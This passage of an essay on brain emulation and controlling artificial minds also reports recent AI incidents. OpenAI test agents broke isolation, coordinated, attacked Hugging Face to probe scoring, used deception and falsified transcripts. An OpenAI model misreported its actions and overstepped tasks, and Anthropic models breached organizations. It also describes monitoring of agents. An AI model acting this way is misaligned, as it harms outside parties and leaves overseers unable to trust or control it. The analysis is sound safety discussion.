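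They may be right about copying, but researchers first have to find out which details an emulation can leave out. That means discovering what each part of a neuron contributes, which is useful to anyone designing an artificial brain. The fly modellers who trained a network to detect motion were already learning how a particular circuit works.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented joint work with Shulman arguing that emulation would not be a stable stopping point but might help people build safe AI. For example, trusted researchers could be emulated and work on the problem at many times normal speed.

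This plan works only if emulation arrives in time, and it probably won't. AI that isn't based on brain scans is improving quickly, while nobody has yet emulated a worm. An advanced AI might speed up emulation by analysing the scans, but even then a year would be fast, because technicians would still have to preserve, stain and image the tissue. Neurons grown in a dish to study how synapses change take one to three months to mature, and any sensible team would test the method on a mouse before scanning a person.

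Emulated researchers would also be expensive. A data centre too small to run one brain at level 5 could run thousands of copies of a modern AI system. An emulation meant to serve as a trusted adviser might also seem drunk if its synapses learned slightly wrongly.

Emulation could matter more if governments agreed to stop developing other AI until emulation was ready. Suppose that would take 12 months, and the agreement had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month. The agreement would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting long enough. Finishing a month earlier would raise that to 38 percent. Research done now would make much difference only if governments made such an agreement and the research saved well over a month.

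### Minsky's children

Minsky answered the question in his title, "Will robots inherit the earth?", with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw people as one stage of an unfinished evolution, and did not want the work of all the creatures before us to end in "meaningless waste". On this view, our successors surpassing us would be no more a disaster than a daughter becoming a better scientist than her mother.

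Minsky disagrees with de Garis less about what will happen than about whether it would be bad. Chalmers distinguishes between whether a future is good for us and the people we care about and whether it is good from a neutral point of view. He thinks that if intelligent machines replaced humanity, it would plausibly be bad for us, though one could argue that it would be good from a neutral point of view. Minsky's view appeals mainly to the neutral point of view, so it will not comfort someone who wants her own human grandchildren to live.

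The comparison with children is still useful, because parents don't specify their children either. They bring up a person whose brain they don't understand, and it usually goes well. But children start out weak and grow up at the same speed as everyone around them, so adults have many years to notice problems and correct them. A mind-child thinking a million times faster than people would get through 18 years in under ten minutes, which would leave its parents hardly any time to do the same.

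Children also inherit a human nature that evolved over a very long time, including a capacity for affection. An emulation would inherit this too, so Minsky's description fits a copied person quite well. A neuromorphic system would be our child only in the sense that a company is the child of its founders. Minsky asked what our mind-children should know, how many of them we should produce, and who should decide what they are like. He did not say how we could be sure that our decisions would last once the mind-children could change themselves.

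One might hope that a much more intelligent mind would be kinder. Chalmers traces this hope to Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. David Hume, however, thought that reason could serve any goal. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring better morals, though a machine with better morals might reject some of ours.

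### If nobody understands how it works

Critics of neuron replacement often say that neurons interact in ways nobody can fully specify. If so, makers would find it harder to improve an artificial brain on purpose, which should slow runaway growth. They would also find it harder to predict what the brain will do, which should weaken their control. How far either conclusion follows depends on what exactly they don't know:

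| What the makers have | Running faster and copying | Improving on purpose | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical device that no program can describe | Very difficult | Very difficult | Difficult |
| An accurate program that nobody understands | Easy with enough hardware | Mostly trial and error | By comparison with the original person |
| A program that they understand | Easy with enough hardware | Possible | Best, at least until the mind redesigns itself |

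If the critics are right that no program can describe a brain, most fears about runaway ability lose their basis. A designed brain would have no file to copy, and its physics would set its speed. Its owners could build another, but that would take nearly as much time and money as the first, and they might not be able to transfer anyone's memories into it. It is therefore probably inconsistent to believe both that brains are beyond computation and that uploaded minds will multiply out of control.

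An accurate program that nobody understands is more worrying, and Minsky's scheme would produce one if it worked. Its owners could immediately speed it up and copy it. They could not improve it by design, but they could make random changes, test the results and keep the best, as de Garis did with his circuits.

Suppose that one random change in a thousand makes an emulation 1 percent better at some task, and that testing each change fairly takes a month of the emulation's experience. Its owners make a thousand copies, change each differently, test them all at once, and start the next round from the best one. The emulation's ability would double in about 70 rounds. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than people, each round would take about 44 minutes, and all 70 would take a little over two days.

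Hardware would prevent this for some time. A thousand brains running at a thousand times normal speed need as much computing as a million ordinary ones. Even at level 4, that would take about a thousand of the largest AI data centres of 2026. The invented success rate may also be far too high, because a brain's parts are so interdependent that random changes will nearly always do harm. And if the functionalists are right, every failed copy would be a person whom the owners had damaged and then deleted. But none of these obstacles comes from the owners' failure to understand the brain. That failure rules out careful engineering but not this method, which becomes more practical as computers get cheaper.

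Trial and error would also make a designed brain particularly hard to control. The owners would select for whatever their tests measured, and a month's test of skill shows little about how a mind will treat people over the next ten years. After 70 rounds, the owners would have a more capable mind with 70 changes that nobody could explain, and the original person would no longer be a reliable guide to its behaviour.

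Makers don't have to understand a mind to restrain it, however. The owners of an emulation could limit its speed, refuse to copy it and keep it off the internet. If the inhabitants of a simulated world turn out to be dangerous, Chalmers suggests slowing the world down rather than switching it off, which might amount to genocide if they are conscious. But these limits remove the advantages that made the emulation worth building, so an owner with competitors would be tempted to relax them.

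## What existing AI systems show about makers and their creations

Nobody has built an artificial brain like those Minsky and de Garis expected, so there is no direct evidence about whether its makers could control it. Today's AI systems are the nearest substitute. They don't copy any brain, but their makers can build, run and duplicate them without being able to explain in detail how they work.

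### Training instead of design

Most of these systems are very large networks of simple artificial neurons. The makers choose how to arrange the neurons, what data to train the network on, and a rule for adjusting the weights of the connections between neurons, but they do not choose the weights.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, and its makers want an output of 6 when the input is 2. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, which is 4 too low. The training rule multiplies the error by the input and adds a tenth of the result to the weight. The weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the output rises to 3.6. The next round brings the weight to 2.28, and after ten rounds it is 2.99. The makers never specified a weight of 3, although anyone can see afterwards why 3 is right. The largest networks have many billions of weights, and nobody can work out what such a system will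 do by reading through them.

Makers often continue training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high scores on a task. Different habits may earn the same score, including some that the makers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. Current AI is therefore most like the neuromorphic system in the previous section, whose values are whatever its design and training produce.

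### Where the makers have fallen behind

The clearest example of a system surpassing most experts is in mathematics. The research organization Epoch AI publishes FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. When it launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, published by QbitAI in September 2026, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best systems from one another.

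The engineers who trained this system did not need to know how to solve the problems. This is good evidence that designers can build what they don't understand, at least for a single kind of ability.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that systems saturate tests within months, even when researchers had expected those tests to stay difficult for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

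All these tests have answers that someone can check, and reproducing a study is much easier than thinking of one worth doing. AI systems can also be careless at jobs that a patient person does well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, and they called these agents "often-unreliable".

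### Help with building the next system

Good's argument requires machines to become better than people at designing machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to measure how far its research has moved in that direction. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rates each kind of research task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

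Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they show who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the job would take 74 percent of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74 percent.

In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two, and in September it still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

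METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure might be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The result depends on which models one counts:

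| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, including Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which says METR had two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

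METR was confident that faster growth in training hardware did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If the pace doubled and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. On this simple reading, METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding that AI alone had not doubled its progress. METR still thought the public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

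Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Both figures could be right. If 55 percent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run, went no faster, the overall pace would only double.

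Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AI as mainly a research assistant, with people still controlling the work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

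AI could double the speed of research once without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large, without more staff or hardware. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that this feedback was not yet strong enough. METR's later result doesn't contradict that estimate, because it measures how much faster progress has become, not whether progress would keep accelerating by itself. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement.

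### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

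Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. OpenAI had meant the score to measure a skill, but the agents pursued the score itself.

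The agents were not especially shrewd. They spent much of their effort on deception meant to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. But they organized themselves surprisingly well. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Their behavior looks a little like that of Shulman's groups of self-sacrificing copies, although failing a task is a very small sacrifice, and agents with impossible tasks had little to lose.

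METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a serious problem for makers who can't read a system's weights and so must judge it by the record of what it does.

One of METR's investigators, writing a personal view for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". The team spent only six days at OpenAI, and its data missed a small part of the agents' activity. Nobody has established why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour or whether it emerged unexpectedly. If training rewarded it, the makers could change the rewards, but otherwise they would have much less idea what to change.

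Other developers' systems have also exceeded their limits. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database.

### What the developers did next

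Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), by late September OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models and introduced a new monitoring system and stricter protections for testing.

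OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". But InfoCity reports that OpenAI still plans to use the underlying model as a starting point for further training, so whatever caused the behaviour may carry over unless the company finds and removes it.

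These decisions show that makers can still stop training a system or refuse to release it. None of the incidents shows an AI system controlling its makers, but the attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence that people can step in quickly, because it wound down after many agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then.

People also can't watch this much activity themselves. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed, which comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions. The company's monitoring also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed.

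Competition makes restraint harder, because a company that slows down alone might fall behind. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole AI industry to slow down. METR was already working inside Anthropic by then, and the acceleration it found there continued into October. The Indian Express reports that several rival developers supported Amodei's call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

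METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

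### Why a copied brain might behave differently

A faithful copy of a person would not have learned its values by trying to get high scores, so the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence about what it would do. The attack is more relevant to a copy that its owners had altered by trial and error, because they would have selected that copy for its test results.

The evidence about faster research doesn't transfer easily either. It comes from machine learning, which Chalmers considers an extendible method, unlike brain emulation.

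Being better than people at a task does not give a system control over them. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players for about twenty years but have no power over those players. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused trouble because they could act on other computers. A copied brain without that access could not have done the same.

We can learn even less about consciousness from the July transcripts. One agent that found the others wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A network trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt anything. Chalmers's principle doesn't help, because the network doesn't share any person's fine-grained organization. If a faithful copy of someone's brain produced the same outburst, functionalists would have much better reason to believe the copy was excited.
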